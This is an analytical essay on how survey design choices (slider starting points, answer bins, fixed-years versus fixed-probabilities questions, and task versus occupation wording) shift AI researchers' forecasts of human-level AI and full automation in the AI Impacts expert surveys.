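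If the slider starts on 2040, 20 of every 100 visitors are recorded at 2040 because they don't move it. Another 20 (a quarter of the remaining 80) answer 2040 or earlier because they believe it. That makes 40 answers at or before 2040, so the median is ten answers later, at 2048. If the slider starts on 2072, the same reasoning gives a median of 2064. The starting positions are 32 years apart and the medians are 16 years apart, so the anchoring index is 0.5. Nobody in this example has anchored, yet the index is higher than for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

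Jachimowicz and colleagues' review also can't show what people would do without a default, because it excluded studies that compared a default only with a forced choice. On a timeline form, the equivalent of a forced choice is an empty box.

### How many people leave the handle alone?

Some evidence comes from an experiment on car insurance surveys, *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?* (Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud, 2015). About 3,600 members of an American online panel answered on a phone, tablet or computer. For 22 of the questions, each person was randomly assigned either ordinary buttons or a slider whose handle started at the left, in the middle, at the right or outside the scale. People were told to click the handle if it already showed their answer. If they neither moved nor clicked it, the question was left blank.

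People whose slider handle started at the right, on the most favourable answer, left an average of 7 or 8 of the 22 questions blank. When the handle started in the middle, people left an average of about 7 blank on a five-point scale and 4 on an eleven-point scale. Both groups left more questions blank than people who answered with buttons or whose handle started at the left or outside the scale.

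Many of the blanks probably came from people who agreed with the slider's starting position and did not realize they had to click. Among answered questions on the five-point scale, people whose slider started in the middle chose the middle answer about 85% less often than the other groups. People whose slider started at the right were less likely to choose a favourable answer, and their overall satisfaction scores were lower than those of people who used buttons. A high starting position therefore lowered the reported scores, the opposite of an anchoring effect.

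If the survey had counted an untouched slider as an answer, it would have had few blanks, but about a third of the answers from the group whose handle started on the right would have been the most favourable option by default. Some of those respondents would have meant that answer and others would not, with no way to tell which. A timeline slider that starts on a popular forecast, such as 2040, has the same problem. Untouched answers are easier to spot on a slider that starts on the current year, because few people would choose that date.

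*Where Should I Start?* reports four experiments, of 490 to 3,744 people each, in which the form accepted the starting value as an answer. On scales with 101 points, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider started at that value. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting position had no consistent effect. A slider for the probability of an event usually has 101 points, from 0% to 100%, and a slider from 2026 to 2100 has 75, so timeline sliders are closer to the kind that showed an effect. The extra answers at the starting value could include both people who never moved the handle and people who moved it and came back.

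Hiding the slider's handle until someone touches the scale removes the starting position. In the same experiments, this left few questions unanswered on the shorter scales but more on the 101-point scales. Designers of long scales may therefore have to choose between a visible handle, which can produce false answers, and a hidden one, which leaves more questions unanswered.

### Tick marks and end points

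A slider can influence answers even when it has no starting position. In *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*, Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate how black each of 50 shades of grey was. The slider's handle appeared only when the cursor came near the scale. The shades were evenly spaced between white and black, so the answers should have been spread fairly smoothly too.

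When a scale had five tick marks, the middle one received more than 5.5 times as many answers as an even spread would give, even though the ticks only marked positions and people could click anywhere. Making the ticks so short and thin that the experimenters worried nobody would notice them did not clearly reduce this clustering. Using 21 ticks instead of 11 reduced the peak in the middle from 4.8 times the expected number of answers to 2.2 times. A label that showed the exact value as the handle moved also drew some people to round numbers, such as 50% and 75%.

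Shaded bands worked better than tick marks. A scale of alternating light and dark blocks showed the same divisions as one with 11 ticks, but its answers were spread about as smoothly as those from a plain line. This surprised Matejka and colleagues, so they repeated the test with 80 more people and got similar results.

Tick marks attract answers only when people don't have an exact answer in mind. In a second task, people had to place the handle on a given percentage, and those with labels at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 tended to place it slightly too far from the nearest label. With a target of 54%, they overshot by an average of 1.65 points. A tick at 2040 should therefore have little effect on someone who firmly expects automation in 2043, but someone who thinks "around the 2040s" may click on it. This could make forecasts look more concentrated on round years than people's beliefs are, though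 many people would also enter a round year in an empty box.

The slider's end points had little effect on answers in the one comparison that Buskirk and colleagues made. People reported how many miles they had driven in the past year, either on a slider from 0 to 50,000 or by typing a number in a text box. Similar shares answered 50,000 on the slider (1.5%) and in the text box (1.2%), and the median was 12,000 miles in both groups. The geometric mean was about 7% higher on the slider, a difference that did not meet the study's strict standard for significance.

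This result is only modestly reassuring for timelines. The instructions for the text box also gave people an idea of the range, so the experiment did not compare answers given with and without a range. It also did not compare two sliders with different end points. And drivers know something about how far they drive, whereas nobody has seen full automation arrive.

### What a list of ranges tells people

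The classic experiment on answer ranges varied the end points. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people in Germany how much television they watched each day. One version offered six answers from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other offered six from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a ...". People could report watching more than two and a half hours on either list, so the share who did should have been the same. It was 16% with the first list and 38% with the second.

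Few people keep count of how much television they watch, so they have to estimate it. Schwarz and colleagues explain the result by proposing that people assume the researcher knows the usual amounts and has put them in the middle of the list, with unusual amounts at the ends. Someone who considers themselves an average viewer then picks an answer near the middle. Survey researchers call this the "middle means typical" heuristic, which Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues examine with eye-tracking in *Re-examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First*.

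People who had seen the low list, and so found themselves near its top, later described television as a more important part of their leisure time. The list had apparently changed how they saw themselves relative to other people, as well as which box they ticked. Similarly, in an AI survey, a respondent who expects full automation in 2045 might feel cautious after choosing from a list that ends at "after 2040", and bold after choosing from one that begins with "before 2050".

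People also tend to choose answers nearer the start of a scale, a pattern that *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* (2025) calls a scale direction effect. If this applies to dates, listing periods from earliest to latest should produce somewhat earlier forecasts than listing them in reverse.

Similar effects appear in forecasts, not just in reports of past behavior such as television hours. Economists often ask people to divide 100% between possible rates of inflation over the next year. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's consumer survey uses ten ranges, or bins, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more, with narrower bins near zero. In *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (2023), Christoph Becker, Peter Duersch and Thomas Eife varied the bins in two large experiments. When they moved the bins up or down, the forecasts moved in the same direction, and wider bins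 led to more spread-out forecasts. The average forecast could change by several percentage points, which is a lot given that central banks often try to hold inflation near 2%.

Of these experiments, this one is the most like an AI timeline survey, because people gave probabilities for an uncertain future. But people see prices every week and have lived through many years of inflation, so they have more experience to judge the bins against than they would for a question about full automation.

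### Partition dependence

People may also give each bin too equal a share, whatever the bins contain. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied this tendency, called partition dependence, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They proposed that people start by dividing the probability equally between the categories on the form, then adjust for what they know, but not far enough. A simple formula describes the result for a form with *n* bins:

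reported probability = *w* × belief + (1 − *w*) × 1/*n*.

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to their own belief, between 0 and 1. A person with *w* = 1 reports exactly what they believe, and one with *w* = 0 gives every bin the same probability. The probability of an event that covers several bins is the sum of their probabilities, so when *w* is below 1, dividing a period into more bins raises the probability the person reports for that period.

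If *w* is 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, and there are five bins, the forecaster from the table near the start reports a probability for each bin equal to 0.7 times their belief plus 6 percentage points.

| Form with detailed early dates | Belief | Reported | Form with detailed late dates | Belief | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 10% | 13% | By 2034 | 50% | 41% |
| 2029–2030 | 19% | 19.3% | 2035–2040 | 15% | 16.5% |
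| 2031–2034 | 21% | 20.7% | 2041–2050 | 15% | 16.5% |
| 2035–2040 | 15% | 16.5% | 2051–2070 | 10% | 13% |
| After 2040 or never | 35% | 30.5% | After 2070 or never | 10% | 13% |

The forecaster reports a 53% chance of arrival by the end of 2034 on the first form (13 + 19.3 + 20.7) and 41% on the second. The years up to 2034 fill three bins on the first form and one on the second. Each extra bin adds 6 points, so the two extra bins account for the 12-point gap. If an analyst spreads each bin's probability evenly over its years, the median date is 2034 on the first form and 2038 on the second.

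The formula also predicts the direction of the inflation results. If every bin moves up by 4 percentage points and people's beliefs stay the same, the equal-share part of the answer also rises by 4 points. With *w* at 0.7, that part has a weight of 0.3, so the average forecast rises by roughly 1.2 points. But people might also read the new bins as a hint that inflation will be higher, so we can't tell from the inflation experiments how much of the effect comes from each cause.

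Fox and Clemen found partition dependence both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. People who knew more about a subject showed less of it, which corresponds to a higher *w* in the formula. Leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping other people state probabilities, also showed it. Fox and Clemen tested other explanations, such as the possibility that a separate category brings more reasons to mind, and concluded that these could not account for all of the effect.

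The value of *w* varies from person to person, and the formula treats every bin alike, which is probably too simple for an open-ended bin such as "after 2070 or never". Someone who is certain that AI can't automate all work by 2028 may enter 0% for the bin covering that period, while the formula gives 6%. The formula is more useful for judging which of two forms is likely to produce earlier dates than for correcting the answers.

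### Do markets remove the bias?

A prediction market gives people a reason to correct such errors. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so the price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. If a bin's contract is overpriced, anyone who notices can profit by selling it.

Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Craig Fox and Thomas Langer tested whether this is enough in *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field* (2013). They divided the same set of outcomes into different bins for different groups of traders. They did this in a two-hour laboratory experiment and in markets on basketball and World Cup football that ran for several weeks. In both, prices leaned towards an equal share for each bin, and an outcome cost more when the researchers split it into several contracts than when they sold it as one.

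They found a similar pattern in existing markets for economic statistics and in betting on horse races. Nobody had randomly assigned the bins there, so other explanations are possible. For example, bettors might overpay for outsiders because they enjoy a long shot, which would also make prices more equal. But the researchers argue that no such alternative explains all four sets of results.

Competition between traders does not easily remove the bias, because prices can be wrong and still add up to 100%. Suppose two websites use the two forms in the table and their prices match the reported probabilities. A trader could buy "by 2034" for 41 cents on one site and sell the three matching contracts for 53 cents in total on the other, for a certain profit of 12 cents. No such risk-free trade exists on either site alone, so a trader there would have to be confident that the prices were wrong, and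 might wait eight years to be paid for a contract on AI in 2034.

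## Why do AI researchers give later dates when asked for probabilities?

The experiments on insurance, television and inflation provide only indirect evidence of how people forecast AI. ESPAI includes an experiment on AI timelines, because it randomly assigns each respondent to forecast in years or in probabilities. Respondents who give probabilities forecast later dates. In 2023, their forecasts put a 50% chance of HLMI twice as far away as the forecasts of respondents who gave years.

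### How the survey works

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey. It contacted everyone whose address it could find among those who had recently published at any of six leading AI venues. About 15% took part, which gave Grace and colleagues 2,778 respondents. The 2022 survey had 738, from two conferences, and the 2016 survey had 352. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods, the invitation offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be more likely to reply than others.

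The survey randomly assigns each person only some of the questions, so in 2023 there were 1,714 forecasts for HLMI, 774 for FAOL and about 250 for each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. It also randomly assigns the question format, separately from the questions themselves. Roughly 850 people forecast HLMI in each format, so a large difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

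Respondents type their three answers for each milestone into text fields, so a slider's starting position can't explain the results. People giving up on a format they dislike can't explain much of the results either, because 95% of respondents finished the survey in 2023, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

### The gap in each survey

The effect appeared in the first ESPAI, in 2016, and in earlier trials of survey questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. According to AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, both groups consistently gave later forecasts when they had to state the probability for a given year. The page calls this "modest evidence" and adds that AI Impacts had not seen the bias elsewhere. The Mechanical Turk result suggests that the cause has little to do with how AI researchers in particular think about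 their field.

Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040), and the fixed-years group after 34 (2057). The published forecast of 2047 combines the two. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast from 2022 to 2023, which followed the release of ChatGPT. To test whether that change could be due to chance, the researchers compared only people who had answered in the fixed-probabilities format.

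AI Impacts has since released results from the 2024 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". But the combined date can become earlier whatever the size of the gap between the two question formats, because both groups' forecasts can become earlier together. This happened between 2022 and 2023, when the forecasts became much earlier and the fixed-years group still gave the later dates.

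The effect also appears in answers about specific jobs. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, uses the example of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do this job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier, so the other group's median answer would have been among the latest.

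Some of the spread in the combined results comes from respondents being randomly assigned different question formats, so it is hard to say how much experts really disagree. Adamczewski notes that a purist might describe expert opinion as "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

### What people typed

The figures of 17 and 34 years come from curves fitted to respondents' answers, but the gap also appears in the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%.

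The fixed-years group was asked about 10, 20 and 40 years instead of the usual 10, 20 and 50. To compare the groups at these dates, the right-hand column below shows values for the other group, interpolated linearly between its medians.

| Years after the survey | Median chance in the fixed-years group | Chance implied by the fixed-probabilities medians |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
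| 40 | 50% | about 77% |

The fixed-years group gave lower probabilities at every date. A few extreme respondents can't explain the gap, because it also appears away from the middle. Among the most cautious 15% of each group, fixed-probabilities respondents put a 10% chance of HLMI at 20 years or later, while fixed-years respondents gave 10% or less even at 40 years. The boldest 15% of each group differed less. Fixed-probabilities respondents reached a 50% chance within 7 years, and fixed-years respondents gave at least 50% within 10.

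The 50% point is at 20 and 40 years in the raw medians, and at 17 and 34 in the fitted curves. The fitted figures are earlier mainly because Grace and colleagues average probabilities across people instead of taking the median person. In the fixed-years group, a minority gave high probabilities, which raised the average answers to 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6%. A straight line between the last two averages crosses 50% at about 35 years, so averaging alone explains almost all of the difference between 40 and the published 34.

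Averaging the other group's answers directly would give a useless result, because some people typed enormous numbers and the mean time to a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. Averaging the fitted curves avoids this problem because it averages the probabilities for each year rather than the numbers of years.

Averaging respondents' curves can produce a 50% point earlier than the median respondent's. For example, three hypothetical respondents might give answers that match the group's 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile. The first reaches 90% at year 15, so might give 95% by year 20. The second gives 50% by then, and the third gives 10%. Their average is about 52%, so the average curve passes 50% a little before year 20, while the median respondent's reaches it at exactly year 20. Across the real respondents, the average curve crosses 50% at 17 years.

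Fitting also distorts some individual forecasts. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. In one of Adamczewski's bad cases, a person gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve implies 99.98%. But he found that replacing the gamma curve with one that matches all three points barely changes the overall forecast, so poor fits are unlikely to explain why the formats produce different forecasts.

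### Which explanations fit?

Random assignment shows that the format caused the gap, but not which part of the format was responsible. The two versions differ in the numbers on the page, the unit of the answer and probably what people think about before answering. The raw medians offer some evidence about which of these differences matter.

A pull towards the middle of the listed years probably doesn't explain the later dates. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 might read them as a hint about when HLMI is likely, but the middle year is 20, exactly where the other group put its 50% point, so the forecast should have stayed roughly where it was.

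This idea doesn't explain the FAOL forecasts. The fixed-probabilities group's medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. The fixed-years group saw 10, 20 and 50 years, all well before 70, so anchoring on them should have made its forecasts earlier. Yet its median chance of FAOL within 50 years was only 10%, while the other group's medians imply about 23%. The list of years therefore can't be the general cause of later forecasts, though it could still delay forecasts for things that people expect soon, like automated shop assistants, for which 50 years is a very late date.

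A tendency to spread answers across the scale explains the later dates no better. Three dates divide the future into four periods, so a person who leaned towards giving each period an equal probability, as in partition dependence, would drift towards answers of 25%, 50% and 75%. For HLMI, the fixed-probabilities medians already imply almost the same chances (23%, 50% and 77%), so the drift would hardly change the answers. For FAOL, it would raise them, but the actual medians were 0%, 2% and 10%.

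A pull towards fifty-fifty doesn't fit the answers either. In the test by Tversky and Kahneman described earlier, people who were asked for the probabilities of given values gave flatter distributions, with too much probability at both ends. That pattern would make the fixed-years group's probabilities for HLMI higher than the other group's in the early years and lower in the later ones, but they were lower throughout.

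The listed probabilities are a more likely explanation. Asking when HLMI will be 90% likely implies that it will eventually become 90% likely. A person who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it never happens can only answer honestly with "never", and may type 100 years to get past the question. In the fixed-years format, that person can keep every probability at or below 67%. Some respondents evidently entered very large numbers to mean "never", which produced the mean of 457,000 years, but others may have accepted the premise.

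This account predicts the largest gap at the high end of the curve, and the gap in the table grows from 13 percentage points to 27. But the groups also differ in the early years. The median times to a 10% chance of HLMI were 5 and 10 years, even though almost anyone who takes HLMI seriously can name a date for 10%. So the awkwardness of the 90% question probably explains only part of the gap, unless it affects the answers to all three questions.

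People tend to answer in round numbers, such as 5, 10, 20 or 50 years, which affects the size of the gap between the two question formats more than its direction. In 2016, the median times to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were 50, 100 and 200 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). When many people choose the same few values, a small difference in opinion can move a median from 20 to 40, so the neat doubling in the raw HLMI answers deserves little weight. But rounding doesn't explain why one format gives later dates on milestone after milestone.

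Another possible explanation, which fits the direction of every result so far, is that each format has its own natural starting point. A person asked for a probability may start from today, when the chance that HLMI exists is 0%, and move up. Stopping too soon would make the probabilities too low, which means late dates. A person asked for a number of years may start from zero and move forward, and stopping too soon would give too few years, which means early dates. Both errors could occur even if the survey supplied no number to anchor on. However, this explanation assumes that people adjust step by step from an anchor, and experiments with time limits found little sign that they do.

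The formats may also lead people to think about different things. When asked "How many years until...?", people may imagine researchers solving the remaining problems one after another and estimate how long that would take. "What is the chance by 2043?" is easier to answer by listing things that could go wrong. This would also fit the direction of the gap and explain why people with no AI expertise show the same effect. But such explanations are easy to invent after the fact. If the gap had gone the other way, someone could have argued that asking about a particular year makes that year easier to picture. AI Impacts tests draft questions by having people talk aloud while they answer, and comparing recordings of this across the two formats would show whether people reason differently.

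### An experiment that would separate them

The easiest thing to test is whether the numbers shown in the question affect the answers. One fixed-years group could be asked about 5, 10 and 20 years, and another about 20, 40 and 80. Both groups would give a probability for 20 years, and any difference between those answers would come from the other years listed, since nothing else differs. Two fixed-probabilities groups could be asked about 10%, 30% and 50%, or 50%, 70% and 90%. If asking for a 90% date makes people accept that HLMI is coming, the group that never sees 90% should give a later date for 50%.

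If most of the original gap remained after these changes, the cause would have to be the unit of the answer or the way people think about the question. A survey could then ask another group for the chance that HLMI will *not* have arrived by each year. People who start at the bottom of the percentage scale would now understate that chance, so their forecasts would become earlier. People who start from the present state of the world, or who think mostly about obstacles, would still give late forecasts. Distinguishing between these last two explanations would require another test, such as asking some people to write down how HLMI might come about before they answer.

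Researchers could also test whether the same person gives different forecasts in the two formats. If someone says HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, the researchers could return a few weeks later with a single question asking for the probability of HLMI by 2040. If the typical answer is about 50%, people's beliefs are stable across the two formats. If it is nearer 30%, the same person gives two incompatible forecasts, and there is no obvious reason to treat either as their real belief. The study would need a control group that answers the same question twice, to account for changes of mind in between.

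ESPAI shows that the two question formats produce different answers, but because each person sees only one format, it can't show whether either changes what a researcher believes after the survey. Recontacting researchers to find out is feasible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that recontacted people who had answered ESPAI in 2016.

### Which format is more accurate?

Grace and colleagues do not know why, and AI Impacts says the same on its page about the bias. Research on other subjects slightly favours asking for probabilities. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008), by Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues, compared the two approaches in an experiment. Asking for probabilities at fixed values had a small but consistent advantage in accuracy and precision. It also produced fewer contradictions, such as saying that a quantity is more likely to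 be below a smaller number than below a larger one. It was slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found a larger difference in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004). When asked for a range that would contain an unknown quantity, people were overconfident and made the range too narrow. The overconfidence almost disappeared when they instead judged the probability that the same range contained the quantity. People who judged given values were also closer to the truth in Tversky and Kahneman's test.

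These experiments are weak evidence that 34 years is a better forecast than 17. They mainly test whether people's ranges are too narrow, but the puzzle in ESPAI is why one group's whole curve lies later. A format can produce sensible ranges around the wrong date. The experimenter can also look up most of the quantities in such experiments, and people usually know something related, as they do with the distance between two cities. People have much less to go on when they forecast HLMI.

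### Do the milestones since 2023 favour one?

HLMI can't be used to score the two formats for years, but the narrower tasks can be used sooner. One of the 39 tasks was solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before solving such a problem, which puts the combined forecast for the mathematical task no earlier than the mid-2040s. A solution in the 2020s would come well over a decade before the typical forecast.

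The fixed-probabilities format gives earlier dates, so it misses by less whenever a milestone is reached before both forecast dates. This would be true even if the earlier forecasts were wildly overconfident, so a fair test also has to count the milestones that have not been reached.

The Brier score does this by taking the difference between the stated chance and what happened (1 if the task arrived, 0 if it did not), squaring it and averaging over all the tasks, so a lower score is better. Suppose, for simplicity, that one format gave every task a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and the other gave every task 15%. The two formats would score equally well if 22.5% of the tasks arrived, halfway between their forecasts. With 39 tasks, nine or more arrivals would favour the 30% format, and eight or fewer would favour the 15% format, however impressive those arrivals were.

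The dates that Grace and colleagues publish for each task combine answers from both formats, so they can't be used for this comparison. However, the anonymized answers are public, and anyone can split them by format. Deciding which tasks have become feasible is harder. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, even if nobody has done it. The researchers also kept every task from 2016 on the list, even if they thought AI could already do it. Such a task would favour the format that produces earlier dates without testing anyone's ability to predict.

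The 2023 survey is also hard to score this soon. The earliest date in its fixed-years format was 2033, so nobody in that group gave a probability for 2026. An analyst would have to read one off the fitted curve, which, for a date that early, depends more on the choice of a gamma distribution than on the respondent's answers.

The 2016 survey is a better source. Its questions were almost identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and its ten-year forecasts came due in 2026. An analyst could compare the share of tasks that AI can now do with the probabilities the fixed-years group gave for that date, and with those from the other group's curves. The result would be less decisive than the number of tasks suggests, because progress on language, mathematics and coding has come largely from the same few advances, so AI tends to become able to do these tasks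 at around the same time. If those advances had taken five years longer, many forecasts would have failed at once, and the same test might have favoured the other format.

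## Why does asking about jobs instead of tasks add decades?

Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed researchers' 2023 forecasts much more than asking for probabilities instead of years. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI, which is defined by tasks, by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL, which is defined by jobs, by 2116, although the two definitions describe nearly the same event. Researchers who answered in probabilities put the date for a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years later than those who answered in years.

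The HLMI and FAOL questions are both about when machines could do work better and more cheaply than people, but HLMI covers "every task" and FAOL covers "all occupations". Grace and colleagues found a large gap between the two forecasts in all three surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2025 | 2036 |
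| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2029 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2027 | 2037 |

Some sources give 2138 as the 2016 forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) because the text of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* has a forecast of 122 years, though its abstract has 120.

Respondents saw one question or the other at random, so differences between the people can't explain gaps this large. The gap also appears in more than one region. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected HLMI in 74 years and FAOL in 169.

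### Are they the same event?

The argument that FAOL can't come after HLMI has three premises.

1. An occupation is a task, or a bundle of tasks. The FAOL definition itself uses "the task" to mean an occupation.
2. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can therefore do every occupation better and more cheaply.
3. If such machines already exist, then people could build them, which is all that FAOL requires.

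FAOL could come slightly earlier than HLMI, since some tasks may not belong to any job. So FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI to arrive by any given year. But respondents in 2023 gave FAOL an average chance of 12.3% within 20 years, compared with 34.7% for HLMI.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes HLMI as "logically required" to come after FAOL. It also points out that respondents expected HLMI before the automation of AI researchers, a single occupation. The median time to a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for automating AI researchers. Grace and colleagues now put the argument more cautiously, writing that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close.

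The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Many people use "task" for something narrow and well specified, such as folding laundry or transcribing a recording. A job can involve more than such tasks. A surgeon, for example, also has to decide whether to operate and deal with whatever goes wrong. Someone who understands "task" narrowly could expect machines to do every task long before every job. "Machine intelligence" may also suggest mental work, while "labor" suggests physical work. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues wrote that, based on their experience testing the questions, some people might include physical manipulation only when thinking about occupations.

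They also suggested that respondents might take FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. The wording may encourage this reading, since people who answered in probabilities had to say how likely it was that full automation of labor "will happen", whereas the HLMI question was about whether HLMI "exists".

If people read FAOL this way, their forecasts needn't contradict the HLMI forecasts, but they imply that employers would keep paying people for about 70 years to do work that machines could do better and more cheaply. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks this contrast makes no sense and doubts that respondents had thought about what 2048 would look like if HLMI arrived in 2047.

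However, the survey doesn't show that any individual researcher holds contradictory views, because nobody forecast both events. Asking the same people about both would show whether they notice the conflict and, if so, which date they change.

### What else differs between the questions?

The questions about jobs and tasks differ in several ways besides their definitions, as the questionnaires in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) show.

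| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about science | No major negative disruption | None stated |
| Questions immediately before | None about AI timelines | Four occupations, then a job likely to be among the last automated |
| Longest period, for people giving probabilities | 40 years | 50 years |
| Labels, for people giving years | Percentages only | Percentages with "small", "even" and "high" chance |

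AI Impacts made some changes to the order of questions in 2023, but FAOL still followed the occupations.

The assumption about science could make HLMI forecasts earlier without any anchoring, but it can't plausibly explain most of the gap. A war or economic collapse might delay automation, and only people forecasting FAOL had to allow for that. If the two events were otherwise identical, respondents would need to put the chance of a disruption that prevents automation within 20 years at roughly 65% to lower the average forecast from 34.7% to 12.3%. The ten-year averages, 18.3% and 6.0%, would require about 67%. Few people expect a disaster on that scale so soon, and the chance of one should be higher over 20 years than over ten.

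The different periods were a mistake. The 2016 questionnaire had 40 years where it should have had 50, and Grace and colleagues kept the error so that later surveys would be comparable. The longer period might act as a later anchor for FAOL. But respondents who gave years saw no list of dates, and in 2023 their median time to a 50% chance was still 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The labels seem even less likely to matter, since "even chance" and 50% mean the same thing.

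The preceding questions are a more likely explanation. Respondents first forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, forecast that, and finally forecast FAOL. In 2016, the median time to a 50% chance of automation for the occupation they named was 100 years.

That number could act as an anchor, even though the respondent produced it. The earlier answers could instead shorten the FAOL forecast, since the median for truck drivers was only 10 years, but the question about the late occupation was the most recent and the most similar to FAOL.

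The earlier questions could also affect the answer through ordinary reasoning. If a respondent has just said that automating scientists will take 100 years, automating every occupation can't take less. Someone asked about HLMI without those questions may never think of the hardest case. On this account, the earlier questions correct an oversight instead of introducing a bias, and the later forecast is the more carefully considered one.

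The occupations people named in 2023 fit this account. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. So many of the AI researchers had just been thinking about how hard it would be to automate work like their own. But they may have chosen these jobs because they know them well, and people in other professions might have chosen differently.

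Grace and colleagues compared forecasts from 2022 and 2023 by respondents who gave years, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The time to a 50% chance fell by about 12 years for HLMI, 32 for the late occupation and 38 for FAOL. FAOL may have fallen so far because respondents were basing it on the late occupation. But forecasts that start further away have more room to fall, and the estimates for FAOL and the late occupation were very imprecise.

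The survey can't separate these explanations, because each respondent receives a complete set of questions. Someone who gets the FAOL definition also gets the occupations and doesn't get the assumption about science, so random assignment measures the combined effect of these differences.

An extra group that received the FAOL definition without first being asked about specific occupations would help a lot. Comparing this group with the usual FAOL group would measure the effect of the earlier questions. If the new group was also told to assume that science continues undisrupted, it would differ from the HLMI group mainly in the definition. A forecast near 2047 would then mean that most of the gap comes from the earlier questions, while one near 2116 would mean that most comes from how people understand "task" and "occupation".

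### Which date do people report?

Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract, with HLMI first. Other accounts often leave out the later date. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported both in its article on the 2023 survey, but its headline gave only the forecast for AI beating humans at all tasks, rounded to 20 years.

In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey's 2024 preprint. Only seven gave a date for either event. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The six included work on philosophy, law and interest rates, so papers in several fields gave the earlier HLMI date without the later FAOL date.

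If the choice of date in each of the six papers were a coin flip, all six would use HLMI only one time in 64. The preference is therefore probably real, though seven papers from the top of one search are too few to estimate its size. The check also doesn't show why the authors preferred HLMI. They may have wanted an early date, copied the first number in the abstract, or been writing about what AI can do rather than about employment.

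AI Impacts has sometimes contributed to the imbalance itself. When it first published results from the 2022 survey, it gave an HLMI forecast of 36.6 years and had not yet analysed the FAOL answers. It warned that the figure was probably low compared with an overall estimate. When it announced the 2023 results, it covered both questions by writing that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by "1-5 decades". That was accurate, but it left out the 69-year gap that remained between the two forecasts.

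### Can one forecast replace two?

Adamczewski's solution combines the answers to both questions. Since more people forecast HLMI, he resamples the FAOL answers until the two questions have equal weight. He also replaces the average with the median, and the gamma curves with more flexible ones.

| Answers used | How he combines them | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
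| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 50% date for FAOL using the original method is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

Switching from mean to median makes the combined curve steeper. Suppose three people put the chance of automation by 2050 at 2%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. If they put the chance by 2100 at 10%, 90% and 98%, the mean is 66% and the median is 90%. Over those fifty years, the mean rises by 32 points and the median by 80. This also explains the year 2843. A minority of respondents expect full automation only after centuries, or never, and their answers keep the mean below 80% for a very long time.

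The steeper curve could mislead readers because it makes the group look more certain than most of its members are. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it only because it gives the same curve whether he combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

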